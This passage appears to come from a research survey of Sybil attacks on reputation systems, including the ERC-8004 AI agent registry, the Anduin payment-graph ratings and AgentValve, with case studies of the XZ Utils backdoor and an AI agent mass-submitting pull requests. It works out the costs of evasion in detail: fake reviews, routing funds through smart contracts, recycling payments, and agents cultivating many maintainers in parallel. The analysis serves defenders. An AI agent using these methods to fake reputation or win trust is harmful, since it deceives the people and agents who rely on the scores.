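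Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, apply a similar discount to a network in which AI models answer questions and rank one another's answers. For each pair of models, c is the share of rounds in which one ranked the other's answer in the top half. If rankings were random, c would average N/(2(N − 1)) in a network of N models, because half of the N answers are in the top half and a model ranks only the N − 1 that aren't its own. The scheme sets a threshold τ, typically 1.2 times this average, and changes a weight w to

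w × exp(−λ × max(0, c − τ))

where λ is typically between 10 and 20. With 35 models, the average is 0.51 and the threshold is 0.62. If λ is 10, a model that always ranks its partner in the top half keeps only about 2% of the weight for that pair.

The formula's weakness is that it assumes rankings are random, when good models should be in the top half more often than bad ones. If an honest model correctly ranks an excellent one in the top half 90% of the time, the pair's weight falls to about 6%, nearly as low as for the colluders. It would be fairer to compare the pair's rate with how often other models rank the same answers highly. The formula also sets no minimum number of rounds, so after ten shared rounds, about a fifth of pairs that ranked each other at random would already be above the threshold.

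Colluders can also stay just below the threshold and favour each other in 61% of rounds instead of 51% without penalty. Larin and colleagues report that in their simulations a Sybil attack never benefited the attacker when λ was above 10 and joining the network cost far more than taking part in it. They give no data from these simulations, and the condition about joining costs may explain much of the result.

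### Fans, classmates and other innocent groups

Honest groups can meet all of these tests. Suppose a teacher asks sixty students to open GitHub accounts and star the course's software, and none of them uses GitHub again. Each account looks like a throwaway. If the project has few other stars, it also stays flagged after the checks meant to clear innocent projects, because it received more than 50 suspicious stars in a month and they made up most of its total. Similarly, twenty fans would meet CopyCatch's example settings if they liked the pages of all five members of a new band in the week the pages opened.

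Larger thresholds keep small groups like these from being flagged, but they also let small attacks go undetected. Adding more kinds of evidence helps only if the evidence is independent. Classmates may share an internet address as well as a target, and some addresses had more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. Honest conference reviewers can also look like colluders, because specialists in a small field have good reason to bid on the same papers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tests FRAUDAR and other searches on simulated colluders who bid to review one another's papers. The star-shaped pattern around Maze's biggest uploader probably had an innocent explanation too.

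The response to a flag should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Facebook asked suspicious accounts to solve a CAPTCHA, which inconveniences an innocent user less than a suspension would but doesn't keep every attacker out. Depending on the application, between 5% and 15% of the accounts SynchroTrap detected were caught a second time. He et al. say that StarScout's findings alone don't justify punishing anyone, and that a platform would usually need private evidence such as IP addresses.

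### The price of spreading out

An attacker can avoid these detectors by using more accounts or taking more time. Suppose the seller's hundred clients each want 1,000 likes within a week. Without a detector, she could use the same 1,000 accounts for every client, which would cost her $40 at the 2015 price of Twitter accounts.

Under CopyCatch's example settings, she could buy 10,000 accounts and have each one like ten of the hundred pages at random. That would cost $400, or $4 per client instead of 40 cents. She could guarantee that the accounts never formed a forbidden group by retiring each one after four likes, but that would take 25,000 accounts and cost $1,000. These estimates leave out the extra computers and internet addresses she would need to hide the accounts from SynchroTrap. If she kept her original 1,000 accounts and added only 19 likes a week to each page, she would need about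 a year to finish and would lose clients who wanted quick results.

Cao and colleagues prove that SynchroTrap limits the number of actions on any one object even if the attacker has unlimited accounts. But with their example values of a one-week detection period and one-hour matching windows, the formula allows about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. Any practical protection therefore comes from the effort that evasion takes, and some attackers have made that effort. Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2015), in *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks*, found that businesses selling Facebook likes could get past this kind of detector by imitating ordinary users and avoiding sudden bursts of likes.

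## How reputation is faked in a public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a registry of AI agents that opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. An agent that needs a job done can look up another agent in the registry, read its reviews and decide whether to hire it, without going through a marketplace. Anyone who sells fake likes on Facebook has to get past staff who can close accounts and see private data such as internet addresses. ERC-8004 has no such staff, and because a blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, no single company can edit it or remove anyone from it.

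Copies of the registry now also run on other blockchains. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the entries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback, and concluded that the feedback was not a sound basis for deciding which agents to trust.

### What the registry records

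ERC-8004 has three registries. The first gives each agent a number and an owner, and can link to a file that describes what the agent does. The second stores feedback. The third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but had not opened on any of the three blockchains when the study ended.

To leave feedback, a reviewer needs only a blockchain account, called a wallet, and enough money for the transaction fee charged to add an entry to the public record. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls it, and anyone can create as many wallets as they like. The feedback is a number with up to two tags, such as "uptime", to show what it measures. The reviewer can also link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment, but this is optional.

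The registry's only restriction on who may review an agent is that the wallets that own or operate it can't rate it. A dishonest seller can get round this by putting a few cents in a new wallet and rating her agent from there. What appears to be an earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification was stricter. It limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required each reviewer to have signed permission from the agent's owner or operator. The permission requirement would have stopped strangers from bad-mouthing an agent, but the seller could still have approved her own fake reviewers and refused unhappy customers.

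*ERC-8004*'s proposers announced that they were leaving application-specific logic to other software. The registry therefore has no official score for an agent. A user chooses which reviewers and tags to count, and the registry returns their average. The specification warns that counting every reviewer invites Sybil attacks, and its designers expected separate services to identify trustworthy reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services had emerged, so they mostly analysed the average across all reviewers. A buyer who counted only reviewers she already trusted would avoid most of the problems they describe but would have no information about most agents.

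Many of the agents may exist only as entries in the registry. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. One description of a trading agent appeared word for word on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BSC.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a reliable score. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, and a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the result far. Each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it earns. They judged that the average of all feedback in ERC-8004 met none of these conditions.

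Averaging an agent's ratings fails because reviewers use the number for different things, including star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no answers, response times and dollars of revenue. An agent with five stars out of five, 99% uptime and $1,600 of revenue would have an average of 568. Averaging only the ratings that share a tag doesn't always help. On Ethereum, half of the 19 ratings tagged "review" were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were apparently marking out of 5 and others out of 100.

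The registry is even less resistant to a few dishonest reviewers. It accepts ratings as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average almost anywhere. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

An attacker needs more ratings if the reader ignores numbers outside the range from 0 to 100. Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m, and the attacker adds k ratings of v each. The new average is (nm + kv)/(n + k). Setting this equal to her target, τ, and solving for k gives

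k = n(τ − m) / (v − τ)

rounded up to a whole number. If four ratings average 80, she needs 4 × 10/10, or four, ratings of 100 to reach 90. To reach 95 she needs twelve.

The formula also works for bad-mouthing, with v = 0. If a competitor's four ratings average 95, a single zero lowers the average to 76. Ruining a good agent's score can therefore take fewer fake ratings than promoting a mediocre agent. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 after 171 zeros.

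An attacker can skew an agent's average rating without Sybil identities, because the average counts every rating, including repeats from the same wallet. On Base, one wallet had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Extra wallets become useful when the reader counts each reviewer only once, or when a seller wants fake praise to look as if it came from many customers.

The third condition, that ratings come from real interactions, is hard to check because most reviewers gave no evidence. Among ratings with a readable feedback file, between 95% and 100% on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests. Only 6.2% had. The others may still have dealt with the agents they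 rated, since they could have used a free service or paid in another way.

Manipulation is very cheap. The median agent needed one top-mark rating to reach a score of 90, at a median cost of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The 171 zeros would cost about $0.46 at the Base price. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of one rating.

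That median excludes the many agents to which the researchers could trace no payments. It also measures an agent's past income, whereas an attacker gains only the extra business that a better score brings. The comparison shows that almost anyone could afford the attack, but not that it would be profitable. So little money passes through most agents that the attack may often not be worth the effort.

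### Tracing reviewers to the same source of money

Like investigators of token giveaways, Xiong and colleagues looked for wallets that got their first money from the same source. They traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. If one wallet first funded Ben's wallet and Cara's, and Cara's first funded Dan's, the method groups all three. It also links reviewers on different blockchains if the same address funded them.

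| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviewers flagged | Feedback flagged | Rated agents | Rated agents left with no valid feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 1,559 | 15.8% |
| BSC | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 4,310 | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 28,592 | 86.8% |

"Valid" here means only that the method did not flag the feedback. The remaining ratings could still be false.

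Some groups of wallets behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On BSC, twenty wallets with the same funder left 21,863 ratings for only 312 agents. Those ratings made up about three-quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards.

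The shared-funder rule does not link those 80 wallets because it does not count smart contracts as funders. Xiong and colleagues found them by separately tracing who had triggered the contract. A seller who knows the rule could also pay her reviewers through a contract, so the method can miss fake reviewers as well as wrongly flag honest people.

### Why removing flagged feedback lowers some scores and raises others

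Most affected agents on BSC and Base have no score left after the flagged feedback is removed, so their scores before and after can't be compared. Among affected agents that still have other feedback, the median change in score is -11 points on Ethereum, +9.1 points on BSC and close to zero on Base.

Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowers an agent's average if they gave higher marks than everyone else, and raises it if they gave lower ones. On Ethereum, nine wallets with one funder left 90 ratings on just three agents, and 80 of those ratings were 100. If an agent has three flagged ratings of 100 and one other rating of 80, removing the flagged ratings lowers its average from 95 to 80. On BSC, about 73% of the ratings from the group of twenty wallets were exactly 70. If an agent has three flagged ratings of 70 and one other rating of 90, removing the flagged ratings raises its average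 from 75 to 90.

The low marks on BSC look more like the output of a simple program than an attempt to harm competitors. The same score of 70 is repeated thousands of times, and a zero would hurt a competitor far more.

Ethereum has the clearest signs of self-promotion. The method flagged 61% of the feedback on agents with a valid file and a listed service, but only 10% of the feedback on agents with no link to a description file. Among the agents with services that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. Owners who wanted customers would inflate scores in this way, because a high score is useful only to an agent that has something to sell. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated at least 94% of the agents in every category, including 98.5% of those with no link to a description file, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay to promote those.

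### Whether a shared funder means a shared owner

As in token giveaways, strangers can share a funder because they use the same cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges often pay customers from ordinary wallets, so leaving out smart contracts doesn't solve this. Xiong and colleagues describe no other step for excluding exchanges. Following the money back through several wallets makes the error worse, because one exchange can then link people who never used it but received coins from someone who did. Linking reviewers across blockchains can spread the error further.

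Platforms that register agents for other people could cause similar mistakes. Xiong and colleagues identified seven such platforms connected with 9,726 agents. An account linked to one of them, Nookplot, had received 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 to separate addresses. Xiong and colleagues use these platforms to explain why so few wallets seem to own so many agents, but they make no similar allowance for reviewers. If a platform also sends each user a little money for fees, its users will all share a first funder even if they have never met.

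Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the same rule flags wallets that have never reviewed an agent. The 73.5% rate among Ethereum's reviewers would be strong evidence of coordination if the rule flagged 10% of those other wallets, but almost no evidence if it flagged 70%.

Their data on payments also raises doubts. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such citations are worthless as a sign of honesty, because a reviewer can write anything in the feedback file. But 669 of the ratings cited real payments, and only 57 of the 770 escaped flagging, so at least 612 flagged ratings cited a real payment. Some of these reviewers may be real customers who share a funder by chance, while others may be sellers who paid their own agents from a second wallet. It isn't possible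 to tell them apart from the records, because almost all of the payments went into one shared account that holds the money until a job is done, and nothing on the blockchain links a particular deposit to a particular agent.

Reviews from several wallets with one owner can be honest. A monitoring service could check every agent and post the results automatically, perhaps from several wallets. Some common tags on Ethereum, such as "reachable" and "liveness", describe such checks. Xiong and colleagues interpret sweeps across many agents as automated attempts to plant reputations. That interpretation fits the 80 wallets that each gave ten perfect scores, but it is less certain for reviewers whose scores vary.

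Wrongly flagging even a few wallets could change the results a great deal on BSC, where the method flagged only about 45. The twenty wallets that left most of the ratings reviewed only 312 agents, but 3,356 agents ended up with no valid feedback. So more than 3,000 of those agents lost their scores because of the other 25 or so wallets. If a few of these wallets belonged to honest monitoring services, the share of agents with no valid feedback could be far below 77.9%. The evidence against the largest groups is strong, but the overall percentages are better read as the share of reviewers who could be linked than as the share who were fake.

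The study also doesn't show that any buyer was misled. It covers the people who wrote the ratings and has no data on whether anyone read them before hiring an agent.

### Whether agents rate agents at all

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, posted on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David asked whether the agents on Ethereum were reviewing one another. The study builds a trust graph from the feedback given between the registry's launch and 9 June 2026, with an edge from each reviewer to the agent it rated.

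About 95% of the roughly 34,000 agents had no reviewers, and only 35 had more than four. Nearly all of the feedback came from ordinary wallets rather than from other agents. More active agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David suggests this is because they had more chances to receive feedback.

However, AI agents can also use ordinary wallets, and ERC-8004 treats the owner's wallet as the agent's payment address by default. Some ratings that appear to come from people may therefore come from software. The study's finding that few reviewers were identifiable as agents doesn't establish that agents rarely review each other.

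A commenter on the forum asked whether the network might exist but be hidden, because most dealings between agents happen off the blockchain. OB-David agreed that Ethereum's high fees probably hide a lot of activity and pointed to the much larger amount of feedback on Base. In Xiong and colleagues' data, Base had about forty times as much feedback as Ethereum, but only about five times as much once the flagged ratings were removed (roughly 9,100 against 1,800). Graph methods such as EigenTrust would have little data to use on Ethereum, where hardly any reviewer has received reviews itself.

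### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend giving every tag a fixed unit and range, and having one standard tag for an overall rating. Their other proposals deal with how the registry combines ratings and what a reviewer must do to count:

- Use a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings, and limit how much any one reviewer can contribute.
- Require evidence of a real payment or task, or at least show separately how many ratings have such evidence.
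- Make influence expensive, for instance by having reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating.
- Supply a standard Sybil filter that limits the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder.

A median stops a single absurd number from deciding the score, but it protects less against several fake ratings within the normal range. Suppose an agent's honest ratings are 75, 80, 80 and 85. Four fake ratings of 100 raise the mean from 80 to 90 and the median from 80 to 92.5, so the seller needs no more fakes to inflate the median than to inflate the mean. The limit on each reviewer would force her to use four wallets, which adds little to her costs. A limit for each funder would make her find four sources of money, but would also reduce the influence of honest reviewers who fund their wallets from the same exchange.

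Requiring evidence would help only if the registry checked the evidence. Xiong and colleagues suggest confirming that the reviewer paid the rated agent's wallet before leaving the rating. The seller could still pay her own agent and get the money back, so this check would add only the cost of moving the money to the price of a fake rating. A deposit would cost her more if someone noticed the fake and won the dispute.

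Xiong and colleagues found only partial adoptions, in separate projects. Nuwa, a modified version of the registry, limits feedback to the range 0 to 100. QuantuLabs, which makes software for using ERC-8004, has a consistent way to record revenue. A service called Helixa ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. None of these changes protects someone who reads the original registry directly.

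Other developers are working on the missing checks. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, the developers of one project say they have released software that settles disputes about an agent's work and writes the outcome to both the validation and reputation registries. The software can be useful only where a validation registry is running.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities on different blockchains, so that a penalty on one still counts if the agent later removes the link. Xiong and colleagues advise against sharing reputations across blockchains until each registry can resist manipulation, because false scores from the weakest one would spread to the others. Shared penalties would make whitewashing harder for an agent that wants to keep its identity, but an owner could still escape them by registering a completely new agent.

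## Rating AI agents by the payments between them

A fake rating in the ERC-8004 registry can cost as little as $0.0027, because a reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. Purchases from honest businesses are harder to fake, since those businesses keep the money. Ramji and colleagues at Circle Research used this difference to design Anduin. It rates providers (sellers of data, software or computing to AI agents) using payments that public blockchains already record, instead of reviews.

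### How software pays for a web request

The payments use x402, a protocol that started at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and is named after a long-unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required". Suppose Ana's agent needs to get a document translated. As Coinbase describes the exchange, the agent sends a request, and the translation service replies with a price, an address to pay and the kinds of payment it accepts. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. A third party called a facilitator verifies the payment, the service does the work, and the facilitator then settles the payment, usually on a blockchain. Ana doesn't need an account with the service.

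The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent prepared an advertising campaign for a protein bar. The agent bought social media research from one provider and eight images from another, making nine payments within a budget that a marketing agency had approved.

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments from 16 blockchains, covering 157 days between March and August 2026. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 providers a total of only $6.1 million, and the median payment was $0.01.

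Circle (2026) says that 99.3% of x402 payment volume settles in USDC, Circle's digital currency tied to the dollar. The company therefore gains if agents trust and use these payments. Anyone can check the proof behind Anduin, but the experimental results would be more convincing if researchers outside Circle reproduced them.

### From familiar providers to new ones

Anduin's trust graph has buyers on one side and providers on the other. Each edge joins a buyer to a provider it has paid, and in the simplest version its capacity is the amount paid over the last 90 days. Every buyer gets its own ratings, which Anduin calculates in four steps:

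1. Find the providers Ana has already paid, such as the translation service.
2. Find the other buyers who have paid those providers. Ben is one of them.
3. Find the providers that those buyers have paid and Ana hasn't. Ben also pays a map service, so it becomes a candidate.
4. Rate each candidate from the three amounts on every route to it. On this route they are what Ana paid the translation service, what Ben paid it, and what Ben paid the map service.

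Ana's own purchases are the starting points, so nobody has to choose trust seeds for the whole market. A provider gets no rating from her if no route from those purchases reaches it.

### Counts that an attacker can fake for the fees

Counting each provider's buyers would be simpler, but the count is easy to inflate. A dishonest seller can open a thousand wallets and have each one pay her own service. The money comes back to her, so she loses only the transaction fees, which Ramji and colleagues put at an average of $0.017 per payment.

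Counting only customers who share a provider with Ana is not much safer. Each of the seller's wallets must then send a tiny payment to the translation service as well as one to the seller's own service, so a fake customer costs two fees and a fraction of a cent. If the rating instead adds up how much these customers spent on the candidate, the seller needs only one fake customer. It pays the translation service a fraction of a cent and the seller's service a million dollars, which the seller keeps.

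Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, proposed weighting each payment by the payer's reputation, which they take from outside evidence such as trading performance. Payments from ten thousand unknown wallets then add nothing to a service's score. But their formula averages the reputations of a service's payers, so a seller whose only customer is one reputable wallet that paid her a cent scores as well as a service with fifty equally reputable customers. She can also lower a competitor's average by paying the competitor from unknown wallets. Shi and Joo reported no tests of the method.

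### Three ways to measure the flow

Bazaar used maximum flow to approve individual trades, and Anduin adapts it to rank providers. Ramji and colleagues compare three versions using a small example. Ana has paid the translation service $4, Ben has paid the translation and map services $8 each, and Cara has paid them $1 each.

The plain version sends flow from Ana through the translation service, then through Ben and Cara, to the map service. Ben and Cara could carry $9 in total, but only $4 can leave Ana, so the map service scores 4. But any other candidate with enough customers behind it also scores 4. In the experiments, 78% of buyers had candidates that tied this way.

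The summed version lets each shared customer use Ana's $4 separately, since two customers who chose the same service are better evidence than one. For each customer it calculates

min(overlap with Ana, amount paid to the candidate)

and adds up the results. The overlap is the smaller of Ana's payment and the customer's payment to each provider they share, added over all those providers. Ben's overlap with Ana is $4 and Cara's is $1. Both paid the map service at least that much, so its score is 4 + 1, or 5.

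Half of Ben's $8 still doesn't count under the summed version. The amplified version multiplies Ana's edge to the translation service by the number of customers who have paid both that service and the candidate, then calculates the maximum flow. Two customers have paid both, so $8 can now flow from Ana. Ben and Cara share this flow, more than half of which can pass through Ben, and the map service scores 8.

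### Why fake customers have to spend real money

Now suppose the seller lists a service that no honest buyer has ever paid, and that the providers Ana uses are all honest and outside the seller's control. Every route from Ana to the service has to pass through one of its customers, all of which are the seller's own wallets. A wallet can be on a route only if it has paid one of Ana's providers, which keeps the money.

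The payments from the seller's wallets to Ana's providers therefore form a cut between Ana and the fake service. If they add up to $m$, the maximum flow can't exceed $m$. The amplified version increases the capacity of Ana's edges but doesn't change the edges in this cut, so it has the same limit. In the summed version, each wallet adds at most what it paid Ana's providers, so together the wallets add at most $m$. The seller can't raise the limit by creating more wallets or sending money between them.

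To overtake the map service, she would have to spend just over $5 at the translation service under the summed version and just over $8 under the amplified one. Under the plain version, spending $4 would tie her with the map service, but spending more could not put her ahead, because Ana's own spending also limits every score.

Extra identities still help her reach the limit. If she spends $9 from one wallet, her service scores only 4 under the summed and amplified versions, because that wallet's flow can't exceed Ana's $4. If she spends $1 from each of nine wallets, it scores 9. These two versions are therefore not Sybilproof in the strict sense, although the attacker must pay for every point.

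### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on the 90 days up to 21 June 2026. They checked whether each rating's top candidate was the new provider that a buyer paid within the next 30 days. They could do this for 813 buyers, who had an average of 381 candidates each, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time.

For the attack, they added a fake provider to the data and calculated the least the attacker would have to spend to move it up the lists of all 813 buyers:

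| Rating | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating is about as accurate as counting shared customers, since the difference of 0.4 percentage points is only three or four of the 813 buyers. But faking first place costs 23 times as much under the amplified rating, and faking a place in the top 25 costs about 11 times as much.

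Total use looks expensive to fake only because one provider was far ahead of the rest. Overtaking it took 12.8 million fees. The data contained only 136,646 buyers, which suggests that the tested version counted payments rather than distinct buyers.

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. An attacker can do better by choosing which buyers to target. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and under the amplified rating it cost $291, or 2.3% of that spending, to reach the top of that buyer's list. Under a rating that counts shared customers, it would have cost $1.86.

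The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it limits the fake's score to what the attacker pays, while the score she needs depends on the best honest candidate. A payment to a popular provider also counts toward the fake's score for all of that provider's customers. Once the attacker had captured the 79 largest buyers for $5,490, the other 734, who had spent only about $5 each, cost her less than $4 each.

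Accuracy also depends on how Anduin turns payments into edge capacities. The 22.8% and the attack costs both come from adding the $0.017 fee to every payment. Ramji and colleagues also report 23.6% alongside the 20% attack cost, but they got the 23.6% by using the logarithm of the amount spent. They don't give an attack cost for the logarithmic version, which would probably be lower, because an honest customer's $1,000 counts for only 6.9 on that scale. The seller could match it with 73 wallets that spend ten cents each, or $7.30 in total.

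Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider gave the best result, 25.5%. Attacking this measure would take time more than money, so Ramji and colleagues didn't estimate the attack's cost.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof requires all of Ana's current providers to be honest, but the seller can become a provider by selling Ana something useful. Suppose Ana has paid her $5 for a genuine service. The seller can then have a thousand wallets each pay $5 to that service and $5 to the one she wants to promote. She receives all of these payments herself, so the attack costs her only the two thousand transaction fees, about $34. The promoted service scores 5,000 under both the summed and amplified versions. Plain flow through that provider still can't exceed the $5 that Ana paid, so the least accurate of the three versions is the only one that limits this attack.

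The other assumption, that no honest buyer has paid the fake service, stops being true as soon as the attack works. If Ben spends $20 on the service before he notices that it is useless, his payments raise its score with everyone who shares a provider with him. The seller has earned $20 and no longer has to pay for all of her reputation. Anduin can't be used to distinguish disappointed customers from satisfied ones, because it records only that each of them paid. About half of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had just one payment between them, and those buyers could be satisfied customers with a single job to do or people who never wanted to go back.

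Ramji and colleagues treat the seller's payments to honest providers as lost, but she receives translations, data or images in return and may be able to use or resell them. A company that already spends $8,000 on popular services could spread those purchases over many wallets and promote its own service for little more than the fees.

Collusion lowers the cost further. If Ben already spends heavily at the translation service, the seller can offer him a few dollars to buy from her, then privately refund the purchase. His earlier spending now supports her score, though she has paid the translation service nothing. An honest-looking provider could also agree to return most of what her wallets spend there.

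The limit also applies to each fake provider separately. Once the seller's wallets have paid Ana's providers, they can pay fifty of the seller's own services, and each can reach the same score. The seller could then fill the top of Ana's list for the price of first place plus fees, so an agent that compares the ten best candidates might be comparing ten services run by the same seller.

### Who pays the fees, and who the buyers are

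Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied 137 million x402 payments made from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402, and found that facilitators pay buyers' blockchain fees. This weakens the tested version of Anduin, which adds $0.017 to an edge for every payment to account for a fee the attacker is assumed to have paid. If a facilitator pays the fee, a wallet that spends $0.001 gets credit for $0.018, 18 times what it spent. The largest facilitator introduced its own charge in January 2026, which closes some of the gap between credit and spending. Counting only the dollar amount of each payment would close it completely, and would lower the amplified rating's accuracy only from 22.8% to 22.5%.

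Ling and colleagues also doubt that most of the payments represent trade. They classified 21% as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets with signs of a common source, such as a shared funder. Some of these may be a platform's internal bookkeeping rather than fraud, but they aren't purchases by independent customers.

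Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, and the largest campaign of such payments ended before their data begin. They don't describe removing the groups of linked wallets. If one operator runs many wallets that try the same services in the same order, shared customers will predict the next purchase very well, and Anduin could be less accurate on independent buyers than in the tests.

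The graph may also have too few routes to new providers, since a customer who buys from only one provider can't lead Ana to another. Ling and colleagues found that the graph consists mostly of stars, each with one large provider surrounded by wallets that pay hardly anyone else. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair had no customers in common.

The buyers in Anduin's tests were unusual. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data, only 3,656 bought anything in the following month, and the tests used the 813 of these whose first new provider already had at least two customers. Nobody knows how well the ratings would work for the other 99.4% of buyers.

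A buyer with no history gets no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list, which brings back the authority that Anduin was meant to avoid. After one purchase, a buyer gets ratings, but all of them depend on the customers of the provider it bought from. Anduin also treats agents that share a wallet as a single buyer, which mixes their preferences.

The data could also become scarcer. Circle offers a service that collects many small x402 payments and settles only the net amounts on the blockchain, with one fee per batch. This makes payments under a cent practical. But if outsiders can see only the net amounts, they can't tell who bought from whom.

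### Capping losses instead of ranking providers

Ana can't work out from a rating how much she could lose if it is wrong. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar graph to limit the loss directly. Like Bazaar, it sets aside capacity for each payment and permanently removes that capacity if the buyer complains. If honest agents have extended $20 of capacity to a group of fakes, they can have at most $20 at risk with that group at any one time. This limit held in simulations with up to 10,000 fakes.

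Complaints give AgentValve the information about quality that Anduin lacks, but a malicious buyer could complain about good service to use up the capacity between honest agents. AgentValve therefore makes her earn the necessary capacity by paying honest providers first, and it limits the length of each path. If paths can have at most five edges, every dollar she pays can destroy at most four dollars of capacity between honest agents.

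AgentValve needs a set of trusted agents to start the network, whereas Anduin can use any buyer's past payments. Approving a common payment with AgentValve also costs between $0.04 and $0.21, which is reasonable for a $50 purchase but is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment.

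## How AI agents change the speed, scale and stakes of an attack

Anduin and AgentValve make an attacker spend money to gain trust. Older methods such as SybilLimit require effort, because she has to fool another honest person for every attack edge. AI agents mostly threaten the defences that rely on effort, because an agent can write code, answer questions and keep up a friendly conversation for months, work that used to take a person's time.

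### Fourteen months to win one maintainer's trust

XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless improvements. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) sets out what followed. Fourteen months later, by 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. On 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after sending the first improvement, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor, and it became public on 29 March, five weeks after Jia Tan added it.

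Part of this was probably a Sybil attack. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's patches, and a month later a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained part of the project. When Collin mentioned his mental health, Ens suggested that he hand over some of the work. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. In March 2024 more users with unknown names urged Debian to adopt the release with the backdoor.

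Methods that look for large groups would have missed these accounts. Facebook ignored groups of fewer than about 200, and StarScout looked for groups of at least 50. Two or three accounts were enough here because they were pressuring one overworked volunteer and didn't have to outvote many other users.

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, received an email from "Kai Gritun". According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the sender said it was an autonomous AI agent and claimed that OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had accepted at least six of its contributions. The account had reportedly opened 103 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 95 projects within days, whereas Jia Tan had only four patches accepted in the first six months.

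Those numbers make the two cases look more alike than they are. A pull request is only a proposal, and even an accepted one doesn't give its author control of a project. Jia Tan focused on one maintainer for fourteen months, while Kai Gritun averaged about one pull request per project. Kai Gritun also told Lawson that it was an AI agent, which an attacker would have had reason to hide. Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, warned that agents able to submit so many contributions could create the conditions for future attacks. Kai Gritun built a track record quickly, but it is still only a prediction that an agent will win a maintainer's trust and then plant a backdoor.

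Agents may not be able to shorten the fourteen months by much, since maintainers take their time, but an agent can work on many maintainers at once. Suppose an attacker's agent spends fourteen months on each of 95 projects in parallel, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of gaining control. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁹⁵, or about 62%. A person who could manage only one project at a time would have a 1% chance over the same fourteen months.

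### Eighty-eight agents per owner

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment, vote and earn a reputation score called karma. It became popular in January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, an investigation by the security company Wiz, found that only about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. People could also post as agents, because Moltbook had no way to check whether an account was run by an AI model or by a person with a script.

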